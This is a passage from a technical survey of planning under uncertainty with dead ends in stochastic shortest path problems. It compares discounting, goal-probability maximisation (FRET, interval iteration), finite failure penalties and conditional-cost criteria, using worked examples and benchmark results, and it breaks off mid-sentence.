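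Negative costs can also make the optimal cost violate the Bellman equation. Bertsekas and Yu construct a problem in which the agent enters one of two loops with equal probability. Its running total alternates between 1 and −1 in one loop, and between −1 and 1 in the other. Neither total converges, so they define a policy's cost as the highest value its expected running total keeps returning to. This gives each loop a cost of 1. From the starting state, however, the two alternating totals cancel out in expectation, so the expected total is always 0 and the cost is 0. The Bellman equation would require a cost of 1, the average of the two loops' costs.

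### Discounting as a repair

Discounting makes every total finite. With a discount factor of g, a trap that costs 1 per step has a value of 1/(1 − g). In the two-route example, the agent enters the trap one step after the start, so the routes have these values:

- Long: 10 + 0.05 · g/(1 − g)
- Short: 2 + 0.2 · g/(1 − g)

The two routes have equal cost when g/(1 − g) is 53.3, or when g is about 0.982. Below that, the short route has the lower cost, and above it, the long route does. A discount factor of 0.9 gives the two routes the same values as round 10 in the table of value iteration rounds, 0.99 the same as round 100, and 0.999 the same as round 1,000. Discounting and stopping early both implicitly assign the trap a finite cost.

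Unlike an explicitly chosen penalty, this one depends on when the agent fails. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trap costs 100 if the agent enters it immediately, but only about 37 after 100 steps. Suppose the short route took 100 steps longer at no extra cost. Its discounted cost would fall from 21.8 to about 9.2, below the long route's 14.95. The agent would switch to the short route because it had become slower, even though its risk was unchanged.

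Discounting can also produce the wrong policy for a problem with avoidable traps. The delivery robot correctly takes the lift under the undiscounted criterion, but takes the stairs when the discount factor is 0.999.

This happens because discounting, as the first section showed, is like giving every step a chance of 1 − g of ending the run. If every action costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal, a run that arrives after T steps has a discounted cost of (1 − g^T)/(1 − g), where g^T is the probability that the run lasts that long. Minimising the discounted cost is therefore the same as maximising the probability of reaching the goal before this random end. With a discount factor of 0.999, the robot has about a 99.7 percent chance of arriving before the run ends by the stairs and a 98.0 percent chance by the lift. The small risk of toppling on the stairs matters less than the risk that the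 run ends while the robot is taking the slow lift.

The robot takes the lift only if the discount factor g is above about 0.99994. If it toppled less often, g would have to be even closer to 1, although the stairs would still be the only risky route. Such high factors also weaken the main computational benefit of discounting, that each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most g. With g = 0.99995, this bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction only after about 138,000 rounds.

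### Does discounting find safe policies in practice?

Teichteil-Königsbuch tested discounting against an algorithm that first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then minimises the average cost of successful runs. Discounting found an equally good policy with any factor above 0.95 on Triangle Tireworld and above 0.3 on Exploding Blocks World. In both problems, all failures had the same discounted cost, so a high enough factor gave the safest policy the lowest expected discounted cost. But the required factor isn't known in advance.

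Teichteil-Königsbuch then designed two grid problems in which traps have different costs. In one, the agent must pass through doors that may close permanently. The direct route is safer, but if a door on it closes, every later move costs an extra 3, compared with an extra 1 on the riskier route. With discounting, value iteration and LRTDP both found policies whose probability of reaching the goal was below the maximum, even with discount factors above 0.99.

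In the other grid problem, each door may make the goal disappear, and both routes are equally safe. Discounting produced a policy with the highest goal probability, but that policy took the route with the lower-cost trap, so its successful runs cost much more than necessary.

The two-route example shows why a higher discount factor may not help. If the short route's trap cost 0.2 per step and the long route's trap cost 1, the short route would have the lower discounted cost at every discount factor. As the discount factor g approaches 1, the discounted cost multiplied by 1 − g approaches the average cost per step. This is an instance of the close connection between discounted and average cost that *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) credits to the mathematician Martin Puterman. Discounting therefore leads to the same preference for low-cost traps as minimizing average cost.

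These experiments evaluate discounting by a standard that excludes what happens after a failure, and whether that is right depends on the problem. If a stranded robot keeps using fuel or blocking a corridor, it makes sense to prefer a trap with lower ongoing costs, even at a somewhat higher risk of getting trapped. If the costs in the trap are only there to make the mathematics work, the discounted optimum depends on arbitrary numbers.

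Discounting is also reasonable when the process can really end at random, such as when a customer may cancel a delivery at any moment or a machine has a constant chance of breaking down. If that ending stops all further costs, as it does in this model, then g is the probability of continuing at each step, and we can estimate it from data. Kolobov shows that every discounted problem is a stochastic shortest path problem with an extra goal that the agent reaches with probability 1 − g at each step. The standard theory then applies in full, but the agent's task has changed, because a cancelled delivery now counts as reaching the goal.

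## Maximising the probability of reaching the goal

When every policy risks a trap, the simplest replacement for minimising expected cost is to ignore cost and choose the policy most likely to reach the goal. Planning researchers call this criterion MaxProb. Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (2011), motivate it with the shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Minimising cost would require assigning costs to inserting control rods, adjusting the coolant and, above all, a failed shutdown. These costs are hard to estimate, and MaxProb doesn't need them. The International Probabilistic Planning Competition used a similar standard in 2008, when it ran each planner's policy 100 times per problem and counted how often it reached the goal.

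### The goal-probability equation

The highest goal probability is 1 at the goal. Everywhere else it satisfies

P(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · P(s′)

This is the Bellman equation without the costs and with a maximum in place of the minimum. It describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward.

In the version where one lift ride in a million drops the delivery robot down the shaft, each ride reaches the office with probability 0.1 and returns the robot to the dock with probability 0.899999. If the robot always uses the lift, its probability p of reaching the goal from the dock satisfies p = 0.1 + 0.899999p, so p = 0.1/0.100001, or about 0.99999. The robot reaches the goal with probability 0.999 if it takes the stairs, so it should take the lift.

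### False solutions

As with the free traps in the previous section, the equation doesn't determine the value of a trap. We can solve this by finding the traps and setting their values to 0. But the equation also doesn't determine the values of loop sets with an exit, and we don't know their correct values in advance.

Consider a robot that can walk from a hallway to a lobby and back. From the lobby it can also cross an icy yard, which gets it to the goal with probability 0.6 and leaves it stuck in a trap with probability 0.4. The true goal probability is 0.6 from both rooms. With the trap fixed at 0, value iteration gives these estimates for the hallway and the lobby:

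| Starting estimates | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

If both rooms start with a value of 1, they stay at 1 forever, because each room's value is justified only by the other's. Any shared value from 0.6 to 1 solves the equation. Going around the loop doesn't change the value, just as waiting at the locked door added no cost.

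A policy based on the correct values can still never reach the goal. In the lobby, crossing the yard and walking back to the hallway both have a value of 0.6, so a planner that breaks ties arbitrarily may send the robot back and forth forever. Kolobov and colleagues avoid this by building the policy backwards from the goal. They give a state one of its best actions only if that action might lead to the goal or to a state that already has an action.

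### Starting from zero

If the estimates start at 0 everywhere except the goal, then after k rounds they equal the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps. They never decrease, and they converge to the true values because those values are the smallest solution of the equation (*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, 2018).

Heuristic search, however, can't start from zero, because it needs optimistic estimates, meaning estimates no lower than the true probabilities. The obvious choice is 1 for every state, but a search that starts there can converge to a false solution.

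### Collapsing loop sets

FRET, the algorithm from the 2011 paper, makes heuristic search work from optimistic estimates. The name stands for "find, revise, eliminate traps", where "traps" means loop sets. It repeats these steps:

1. Run a heuristic search until no state reachable under the current policy needs updating.
2. Draw the graph of all states that the agent can reach from the start by actions that currently look best, including ties.
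3. In this graph, find each group of connected non-goal states that no best-looking action leaves.
4. If no action of any kind leaves the group, set its values to 0. Otherwise, set them all to the value of the best action that might leave it.

FRET stops when the last step changes nothing. Suppose all four states in the icy-yard problem, including the trap, start at 1. The search finds nothing to update, but the trap is a group without an exit, so FRET sets it to 0. In the next round, crossing the yard is worth only 0.6, while walking between the rooms still appears to be worth 1, so the two rooms form a group that no best-looking action leaves. The group's only exit is the yard, so FRET lowers both rooms to 0.6. A third round changes nothing, so FRET stops.

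Lowering the values in this way never makes them lower than the true values. A run that starts in the group and reaches the goal must leave by one of the exits, and the agent can get to any exit without reducing its probability of reaching the goal. All states in the group therefore have the same true value, and FRET can merge them into one state.

In the first test, on 15 Exploding Blocks World problems, FRET solved six before it ran out of memory, and value iteration solved four. But only FRET had a trap detector. When Steinmetz and colleagues gave value iteration one too, it also solved six, so the original result is weak evidence that FRET's search itself is better.

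### Counting visits with a linear program

We can also avoid the equation and work with expected visit counts. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The highest goal probability is the solution of this linear program:

- Maximise Σ x(s, a) · T(s, a, goal) over all non-goal states s and their actions a.
- For every non-goal state s, require Σ x(s, a) ≤ start(s) + Σ x(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s), where start(s) is 1 for the start state and 0 for all others.
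- Require every x(s, a) to be at least 0.

The constraint means the agent can't act in a state more often than it arrives there. Because the constraint is an inequality, runs may end in a trap. The objective is to maximise the expected number of arrivals at the goal, which equals the probability of reaching it because the agent arrives at most once.

Loops do not affect the maximum, which is 0.6. The robot can walk between the hallway and the lobby any number of times, but each extra departure needs an extra arrival, so it still crosses the yard at most once. For the two-route example, the program maximises 0.95 · x(long) + 0.8 · x(short), where the two counts add up to at most 1, so it assigns the whole count to the long route. The agent turns counts into a policy by choosing each action in a state with probability proportional to its count.

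Linear programs can be solved exactly in polynomial time, but Haddad and Monmege (2016) write in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* that such methods don't seem to scale to large systems. The main advantage of linear programs is flexibility. For example, expected cost is also a weighted sum of the counts, so we can add it to the program, which will be useful in a later section on failure limits.

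### Small changes don't prove convergence

Value iteration started from zero converges to the maximum probability of reaching the goal, but the usual rule of stopping once changes fall below a tolerance can stop it far too early. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 3 in ten million, ends in a trap with probability 1 in ten million, and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that keeps trying succeeds with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, value iteration stops after the first round and returns 0.0000003. A smaller tolerance would help in this case, but for any tolerance, the same error occurs in some problem with slower convergence.

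The error also occurs in widely used software. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm, two programs for verifying systems with random behaviour, on a small problem whose true answer is 0.75. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the result was 0.7497. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that until about a decade ago, value iteration in popular tools gave only lower bounds, with no sound rule for when to stop. Researchers knew a number of rounds that would always be enough, but it grows exponentially.

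Interval iteration, which two groups discovered independently, solves this by running value iteration twice. One set of estimates starts at 0 and rises, and the other starts at 1 and falls, with the goal fixed at 1 and the traps at 0 in both. The true value always lies between them, so when the two differ by less than twice the permitted error, their midpoint is within that error of the true value.

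The upper estimates converge to the true values only if the problem has no loop sets outside the goal and the traps. In the icy-yard problem they would stay at 1, so the method would never stop. The planner therefore has to collapse the loop sets first. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) summarises the procedure, which merges the sets that have no exit into a single trap and shrinks each of the others to a single state. The equation then has exactly one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting estimates.

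After this step, every policy eventually ends in the goal or a trap. The gap between the two bounds after n rounds is at most the highest probability, under any policy, that a run has reached neither within n steps. Haddad and Monmege prove that this probability shrinks geometrically, but it may shrink slowly. In the example with the ten-million odds, getting the error below one in a million takes about 33 million rounds. Quatmann and Katoen's small problem took roughly 300,000 rounds.

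Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration is often faster than interval iteration because it uses the runs that have already ended to estimate what will happen to the rest. For a fixed policy, let r be the probability that a run from some state reaches the goal within k steps, and w the probability that it is still undecided after k steps. If u is the highest true goal probability of any undecided state, then the state that attains it satisfies u ≤ r + w · u, so u ≤ r/(1 − w). Since we don't know which state that is, we take the largest such ratio over all undecided states as a safe upper bound on their goal probabilities. By the same argument, the smallest ratio is a safe lower bound. The slow example has only one undecided state, and after one round its ratio is 0.0000003/0.0000004, or exactly 0.75. Quatmann and Katoen extended the method to problems with a choice of actions and measured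 an average speed-up of about 20 percent over interval iteration on their benchmarks.

### What newer solvers have changed

More recent work has mostly extended these guarantees to more problems and made the software more trustworthy. The 2018 method worked only after the loop sets had been collapsed. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) extended it to problems that contain loop sets and to games in which an opponent chooses some of the actions.

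A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers because of rounding or programming mistakes. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that causes trouble on only one of 78 benchmark models, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. They wrote a computer-checked proof that interval iteration is correct and used it to derive a program that controls the direction of rounding so that the bounds remain valid. The program is competitive in speed with unverified tools.

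Saarland University's planning software, *AI 24/25 Project Software*, implements interval iteration for goal-probability problems and includes a component that finds the loop sets.

### A comparison on 1,089 problems

The largest comparison of planning algorithms for this criterion is still the 2016 study by Steinmetz and colleagues. They used problems from planning competitions, delivery problems with limited resources, and simulated attacks on computer networks, and limited each run to 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. Of these problems, 164 have cycles. In the other 925, the agent can never return to an earlier state, usually because every action uses up part of a budget. These problems contain no loop sets, so FRET isn't needed.

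The table shows how many problems some of the main methods solved. LRTDP is one of the heuristic search algorithms from the previous section.

| Method | No cycles, no trap detector | No cycles, with detector | Cycles, no trap detector | Cycles, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 546 | 658 | 81 | 83 |
| LRTDP, with original FRET for cycles | 581 | 718 | 81 | 84 |
| LRTDP, with revised FRET for cycles | 581 | 718 | 96 | 105 |

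On the problems without cycles, adding a trap detector to value iteration helped more than replacing value iteration with heuristic search, and combining the detector with search helped most. Search helped even without a detector, when every estimate of the probability of reaching the goal started at 1, which surprised the researchers. It helped because one bad outcome can be enough to reject an action, and the search can then skip the states that the action's other outcomes lead to.

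Value iteration was often faster on the problems it could solve. When a problem has no cycles, it can work backwards from the end states and update each state only once. It failed only when it ran out of time or memory while listing the states.

On the problems with cycles, the original FRET barely outperformed value iteration. When every estimate is 1, almost every action ties for best, so FRET's graph covers nearly all the states. The revised version includes only the actions that the current policy has chosen. This usually leaves a much smaller graph, but the algorithm may need many more rounds. On NoMystery, a delivery benchmark with an uncertain road map, the revised version averaged over 20,000 rounds, compared with 11 for the original, and solved four problems instead of five.

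On problems with cycles, the planners treated a state as settled when an update changed its value by at most 0.00005, but the error in that value can be larger than that. Problems without cycles need no tolerance, so their results don't have this source of error.

Steinmetz and colleagues also tried merging states that behave identically before running value iteration. With this method, their planner solved Triangle Tireworld problems with side lengths up to 74, even with a limited budget. The standard benchmark stops at 20. The best earlier planner reached 70, but its policies are optimal only when the goal can be reached with certainty. In many other domains, finding the states to merge took too long to be worthwhile.

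### Asking an easier question

Often we don't need the exact maximum probability. A network administrator may only want to know whether an attacker can reach the customer database with a probability above 1 percent. Steinmetz and colleagues study how to decide whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability, and how to find a policy whose probability of reaching it is within a given distance of the maximum.

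Both allow a planner with lower and upper bounds to stop early. Suppose we ask whether the agent in the two-route example can reach the goal with probability at least 0.9. Once the planner has evaluated the long route, it has a lower bound of 0.95 and can answer yes without evaluating the short one. If we ask for 0.97, it has to show that neither route achieves that probability.

Early stopping let the planners solve about 8 percent more problems when the required probability was 0.2 and 7 percent more when it was 0.9. Required probabilities in between tended to be harder because they were more often close to the true maximum. In the network attack problems, where the true probabilities are usually low, the planners could quickly show that an attacker's chance of success was below 0.2, but took a long time to show that it was below 0.1.

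Finding a good policy is often much easier than proving it optimal. On problems without cycles, a simple depth-first search that kept only lower bounds found an optimal policy sooner than LRTDP in 56 percent of the harder cases that both solved. But the search must explore every state to rule out a better policy, unless it finds one that always succeeds. This matters little if we only need a policy that is good enough.

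Early stopping made almost no difference on most of the problems with cycles. The planners either solved a problem completely or made no progress, with the bounds still at 0 and 1 when time or memory ran out.

### The long route wins at any price

In the two-route example, the long route reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and the short route with probability 0.80, so the criterion selects the long route. It would still do so even if the long route cost 10 million instead of 10, or if the short route succeeded with probability 0.9499. This may be what we want for a reactor shutdown, but it also means that the person with the concert ticket should charter the jet even if the jet costs a thousand times as much as the ticket.

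The criterion also ignores cost when policies are equally likely to reach the goal. If a third route cost 1,000 and had a goal probability of 0.95, it would tie with the long route. With avoidable traps, all proper policies tie at 1, whatever their cost. An agent at the locked door that waits a million steps before using the key scores as well as one that uses it immediately. A planner can break such ties by cost, as a later section explains, but the agent would still accept any cost for a slightly higher chance of success.

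## Charging a finite penalty for failure

Adding a finite penalty D to the cost of every run that fails limits how much extra cost the planner will accept for a slightly better chance of success. The planner then minimises expected cost as usual. In the two-route example, if a run ends with this penalty as soon as the agent enters the trap, the long route has an expected cost of 10 + 0.05D and the short route 2 + 0.2D. Both costs are finite, so the planner can compare the routes again.

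Some failures have a finite cost. Kolobov and colleagues argue this with the concert trip from the first section, where missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket. Suppose the ticket cost 500, the flight with a layover costs 300 and arrives in time with probability 0.8, and the jet costs 5,000 and arrives in time with probability 0.99. The expected cost is 300 + 0.2 × 500 = 400 for the flight and 5,000 + 0.01 × 500 = 5,005 for the jet. The jet would be the better choice only if missing the concert cost more than about 24,700. The traveller has already paid for the ticket, so the penalty D should strictly be what attending is worth to them, but the ticket price is a rough estimate.

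A finite penalty can also justify a risk that the agent could avoid. The delivery robot can take the lift, which reaches the office with certainty at an expected cost of 20 actions, or the stairs, which take 2 actions but make it topple once in a thousand climbs. If the penalty for toppling is 5,000 actions, the stairs save 18 actions per trip and add an expected penalty of only 5.

### Charging on entry

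The obvious rule is to charge D when the agent enters a trap and end the run there. This works well if the modeller knows which states are traps. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), a robot crosses a grid with moving obstacles, and each move may slip sideways into a neighbouring cell. A collision sends the robot to a crash state with a known penalty.

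In most planning problems, the planner has to find the traps while it plans. Kolobov and colleagues also point out that the rule can make a state with some hope of success cost more than a trap. Suppose that a state's only action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a trap. Its expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

If D is 100 and ε is 0.1, the action costs 10.1 and the expected penalty is 90, for a total of 100.1. The trap costs 100, so the planner enters it directly instead of entering a state with a 10 percent chance of success.

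Kolobov and colleagues write that increasing D can't resolve this, but that is only because the action's cost in their example grows with D. If the action still cost 10.1 and D were 200, the state would cost 190.1, less than the trap's 200. The example does show that no single value of D prevents the anomaly in every problem.

The anomaly arises because the agent in this model can't decline an attempt that isn't worth making. The attempt costs 10.1 and reduces the expected penalty by only 10.

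### Capping every value at D

The repair by Kolobov and colleagues is to let the agent decline. In any state where the expected cost of carrying on is D or more, it pays D and the run ends. No state can then cost more than D, and the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = min( D, min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ] )

This is equivalent to adding a give-up action to every non-goal state. The action costs D and always leads to the goal, but only to stop further costs. When we calculate a policy's real probability of reaching the goal, we therefore have to count runs that end by giving up as failures.

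The give-up action turns the problem into an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. Giving up immediately is a proper policy from every state, so the first standard assumption holds. Kolobov and colleagues require every policy that may run forever to have infinite expected cost, so the second holds too. The modified equation therefore has exactly one solution, value iteration converges to it from any starting estimates, and the usual heuristic search algorithms work once they use this equation.

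The traps don't have to be identified in advance. In the two-route example with D = 20, the estimate for the trap rises by 1 per round, as before, but now it stops at 20. From round 21 on, the estimate for the start is 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6, and the planner recommends the short route.

The cap has to apply in every state the agent reaches. Kolobov and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of a single policy, but it caps only the total expected cost from the policy's starting state. Read literally, that formula would give both routes a cost of D, because both have infinite expected cost without the penalty. The Bellman equation and their verbal description give the intended result.

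Even with the cap, the estimate for a free trap stays at zero if it starts there, so value iteration would choose the short route however large D was. The requirement that endless runs have infinite cost therefore still matters. A modeller with a free trap can add a small cost per step or set the trap's value to D.

Some planners used the modified equation before anyone had analysed it. Bonet and Geffner's miniGPT, for example, lets the user choose D and applies the cap in several algorithms. A later section covers the algorithm in *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026), which learns from experience and uses a finite penalty.

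### How the choice of route depends on D

In the two-route example, the agent has three options, and the cheapest depends on D:

| D | Give up at the start | Short route | Long route | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 10.05 | Give up |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 10.5 | Short |
| 50 | 50 | 12 | 12.5 | Short |
| 100 | 100 | 22 | 15 | Long |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 202 | 60 | Long |

The agent gives up if D is below 2.5, the value at which D = 2 + 0.2D. It takes the short route if D is between 2.5 and about 53.3, and the long route above that. The second threshold is the long route's extra cost per failure avoided, since a hundred trips by that route cost 800 more and result in 15 fewer failures. Value iteration without a penalty switched routes at the same number, but the switch now depends on the penalty the modeller chose rather than on the number of rounds.

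Increasing D never makes the agent more likely to fail. Each extra unit of D raises a policy's expected cost by its probability of failure, so the expected costs of riskier policies rise faster. If a riskier policy's expected cost is already at least as high as a safer one's, it remains so as D grows.

This suggests adjusting D until the goal probability is high enough, but that probability changes in jumps. Here it goes from 0 to 0.80 to 0.95, and no value of D makes the agent aim for 0.9. Some policies are not optimal for any value of D. A third route that cost 7 and succeeded with probability 0.86 would have a lower expected cost than the short route only if D were above 83.3, and a lower expected cost than the long route only if D were below 33.3.

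### A penalty high enough for the safest policy

In the two-route example, any penalty above 53.3 makes the route with the higher goal probability optimal. Kolobov proves in the 2013 thesis that every problem of this kind has a finite threshold for D above which every optimal stationary policy has the highest possible goal probability. This theorem replaces a stronger claim in the 2012 paper, which the next section discusses.

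The proof splits the expected cost of a policy into two parts:

expected cost = expected spending before the outcome is settled + D × probability of failure

The outcome is settled when the agent reaches the goal or a state from which its policy can no longer reach it. A finite problem has finitely many stationary policies, so the expected cost before the outcome is settled can vary only within a finite range. The spread is the width of this range. The gap is the smallest amount by which any policy, including giving up immediately, falls short of the maximum goal probability from some state. Choosing a policy that falls short can save at most the spread, but it raises the expected penalty by at least the gap times D, the penalty for failure. If D is larger than the spread divided by the gap, the saving can't make up for the extra penalty.

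In the two-route example, costs range from 0 to 10 and the gap is 0.15, so the formula gives a threshold of 66.7. A lower threshold would also work, because the proof compares the highest-cost policy with the lowest-cost one conceivable.

The threshold can be very large when two policies have almost the same goal probability. If the short route succeeded with probability 0.9499 instead of 0.80, the agent would take it unless D were above 80,000. The delivery robot's lift drops it down the shaft once in a million rides, and a trip takes about ten rides, so about one trip in 100,000 fails. Compared with the stairs, the lift costs about 18 more and lowers the probability of failure from 0.001 to 0.00001, a difference of 0.00099. The robot therefore takes the lift only if D is above 18/0.00099, or about 18,200.

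The formula depends on how close the goal probabilities of different policies are, and working this out would already reveal which policy is safest. Kolobov knows of no principled way to choose D in advance, but reports that a sufficient value is often easy to guess by inspecting the problem. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) starts from a required goal probability and derives a reward for reaching the goal that is high enough to guarantee it. The paper's formula applies to a utility function, a type of criterion covered in a later section, and not to the plain penalty.

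### Is it faster than maximising goal probability?

With a high enough penalty, planners can also find a policy with the highest goal probability. Kolobov and colleagues tested this approach in 2012 on their 21 problems from Exploding Blocks World and Drive. They looked for a penalty that would be easy to justify and chose D = 500. They compared this with a method that treats the penalty as infinite, so it maximises the goal probability first and only then considers cost. Both methods searched with LRTDP.

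With D = 500, the finite-penalty method found a policy optimal under both criteria on all 21 problems and was at least ten times faster. The difference in memory use was sometimes smaller, because on some problems both methods visited nearly every state the agent could reach.

The infinite-penalty method was slow because it used FRET to find the highest goal probability. FRET has to build a graph of all the reachable states to confirm its starting estimates of 1, even when they are correct because the goal can be reached with certainty from everywhere. The speed difference was therefore largest on problems with no traps or only avoidable ones.

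Kolobov and colleagues then checked whether the finite-penalty method was fast only because the penalty, D = 500, was small. If a trap costs 1 per step and its estimate starts at zero, a planner needs D updates to raise the estimate to D. They repeated the tests with D = 500 million, and the running time grew by a factor of at most 1.5. The planner avoided the slow updates because SixthSense (its trap detector) and its cost estimates identified most traps and set their values to D immediately. When they switched both off and started every estimate at zero, the running time rose by orders of magnitude.

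Planning with a high penalty therefore takes little computation if the planner can recognise traps, but may take a great deal otherwise. The tenfold advantage may also overstate the difference between the two criteria. The finite-penalty search could use estimates of the remaining cost, which don't apply when the planner maximises goal probability. And the infinite-penalty method used the original FRET, which Steinmetz and colleagues later improved by building much smaller graphs.

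### When the price is too low

If D is below the threshold, the optimal policy can have a low probability of reaching the goal. Kolobov and colleagues give an example with two actions. One costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and the other costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, the first action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second. A planner may therefore return either policy, even though the first fails half the time.

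If failure really costs 4, the tie is correct, because the safe action costs 2 more and lowers the probability of failure by 0.5. The tie is a problem if the modeller chose D only because it looked large enough to discourage failure, since the plan will not reflect any stronger preference for reaching the goal than D implies. A simple precaution is to compute the policy's goal probability separately and break ties in favour of safer actions.

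The agent may also abandon a task that it could certainly complete. If the key to the locked door costs 20 and D is 15, the agent gives up, although the key always works. Past costs don't affect the decision, so it would give up even if it had spent 100 to get to the door. This makes sense for a concert, since nobody should pay more to get there than the concert is worth to them, but less sense for the shutdown of a nuclear reactor, where the operators can't pay a fee and stop.

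To prevent this, we can allow the agent to give up only in a trap. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes this rule as part of a criterion that puts goal probability first and cost second, from *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017). If we use the rule with a finite penalty and no such priority, it brings back the state that costs D + ε, because the agent again has to make attempts that aren't worth their cost. It also creates another problem, in which failing early appears to reduce the cost.

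### Cheap failures

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, show that a penalty can favour a policy that is worse in two ways at once. In their example, the agent can give up only in a trap, and the penalty is 10:

| | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal probability | 1 | 0.4 |
| Cost of a successful run | 20 | 25 |
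| Cost of a failed run, with penalty | No failures | 15 |
| Expected cost | 20 | 19 |

The risky policy fails more often than the safe one and costs more when it succeeds, yet its expected cost is lower. Its failures happen after the first action, when the agent has spent only 5, so even with the penalty they cost less than a success and bring down the average. Roche and colleagues call this a failure-seeking bias. The bias is stronger when the penalty is lower, and with no penalty the risky policy's expected cost would be only 13. The safe policy has the lower expected cost if D is above about 11.7.

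The result would be different if the agent could give up anywhere, as Kolobov and colleagues allow. With D = 10, it would give up at the start, which costs less than either policy. With D above 20, it would choose the safe policy. It would not choose the risky policy for any value of D.

The same argument applies whenever some policy always succeeds. If an agent that could give up for D prefers a risky policy, that policy's successful runs must cost at most D on average, because otherwise giving up would cost less. Failed runs cost at least D, so including them can't lower the average. The risky policy's expected cost therefore can't be lower than that of a policy that always succeeds and costs less than those successful runs.

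The bias can persist when the safer policy may also fail. Consider two routes, with D = 25:

- On the first route, the agent pays 1 and enters a trap with probability 0.2. Otherwise it pays another 20 and reaches the goal.
- On the second route, the agent pays 20, then reaches the goal with probability 0.9 or enters a trap with probability 0.1.

The expected costs are 1 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 25 = 22 for the first route and 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 22.5 for the second. Giving up costs 25, so the agent takes the first route, although it fails twice as often and a success costs 21 instead of 20. The first route has the lower expected cost because an agent that fails on it incurs a cost of only 1 before the penalty, compared with 20 on the second route.

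This is a mistake only if the cost of failed runs doesn't matter. If the costs are money or fuel, the first route uses less on average, 17 instead of 20, and the agent is right to count the difference. Roche and colleagues have a different kind of task in mind. If a drone crashes on the way to a wildfire, its flight time did nothing to fight the fire. The operator wants to know how many drones arrive and how quickly, so a short flight before a crash shouldn't count as efficient.

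Their experiments also show how strongly the penalty can influence the result when a planner has a second requirement. They used a Triangle Tireworld problem with 1,302 states, in which each move causes a flat tyre with probability 0.3 and some of the interior stops have spare tyres. The planner minimised expected cost with a penalty for entering a trap, and its policy also had to reach a required goal probability. They varied both the penalty and the requirement:

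| D | Goal probability of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| 5 or 20 | Varied with the required probability |
| 50 | About 0.94, even when the requirement was only 0.15 |
| 100 | 1, whatever the requirement |

With a penalty of 50 or more, lowering the required probability of reaching the goal didn't give the operator a faster route, because the penalty alone already made the planner cautious. With low penalties, the planner took more risks, but successful runs were still slow. When the required probability was 0.02, the penalised policy met it exactly, and its successful runs had an average cost of 39.8. A method that directly minimised the cost of successful runs had the same goal probability and an average cost of 28.4. Roche and colleagues acknowledge that the penalised planner wasn't designed to minimise the cost of successful runs alone. Its policy had the lowest average cost when failed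 runs and their penalties were included.

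## Minimising cost only among the safest policies

A planner can first find the policies with the highest goal probability, then pick the one with the lowest cost among them. Cost breaks ties between policies that are equally likely to reach the goal. The agent at the locked door, for example, now uses the key immediately instead of waiting a million steps. Because this method doesn't combine goal probability and cost into one number, nobody has to choose a penalty for failure.

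In the two-route example, the first stage selects the long route because it has the higher goal probability, so the planner never compares costs. If we add a third route that costs 1,000 and also has a goal probability of 0.95, the first stage keeps both that route and the long one. The second stage then picks the long route because it costs only 10.

Even the safest policy may end in a trap, and if the trap costs 1 per step, the expected total cost is still infinite, so we have to decide which costs to count. Researchers have proposed either counting only the runs that reach the goal, or counting every run but stopping when the agent enters a trap. If traps are avoidable, the safest policies never fail, and both methods are the same as minimising ordinary expected cost. The delivery robot with the harmless lift therefore takes the lift under either method.

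### Counting only successful runs

The first version appeared in two papers in 2012. Kolobov and colleagues call it iSSPUDE, where the "i" stands for an infinite penalty and the rest for "stochastic shortest path with unavoidable dead ends". Teichteil-Königsbuch calls it S3P, for "stochastic safest and shortest path". Both formulations rank equally safe policies by conditional cost, which is the expected cost over only the runs that reach the goal. Planning competitions had already ranked planners by goal probability and the cost of successful runs, but Teichteil-Königsbuch knew of no earlier method for optimising the two together.

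Consider again the problem with the free trap in which the minimum-cost policy chose an action with a cost of −1 and nearly always failed. The problem also has two safer actions, which cost 1 and 2 and both lead to a goal probability of 0.95. With either one, the agent reaches the goal directly with probability 0.9, and after one more action, which costs 1, with probability 0.05. The conditional costs are

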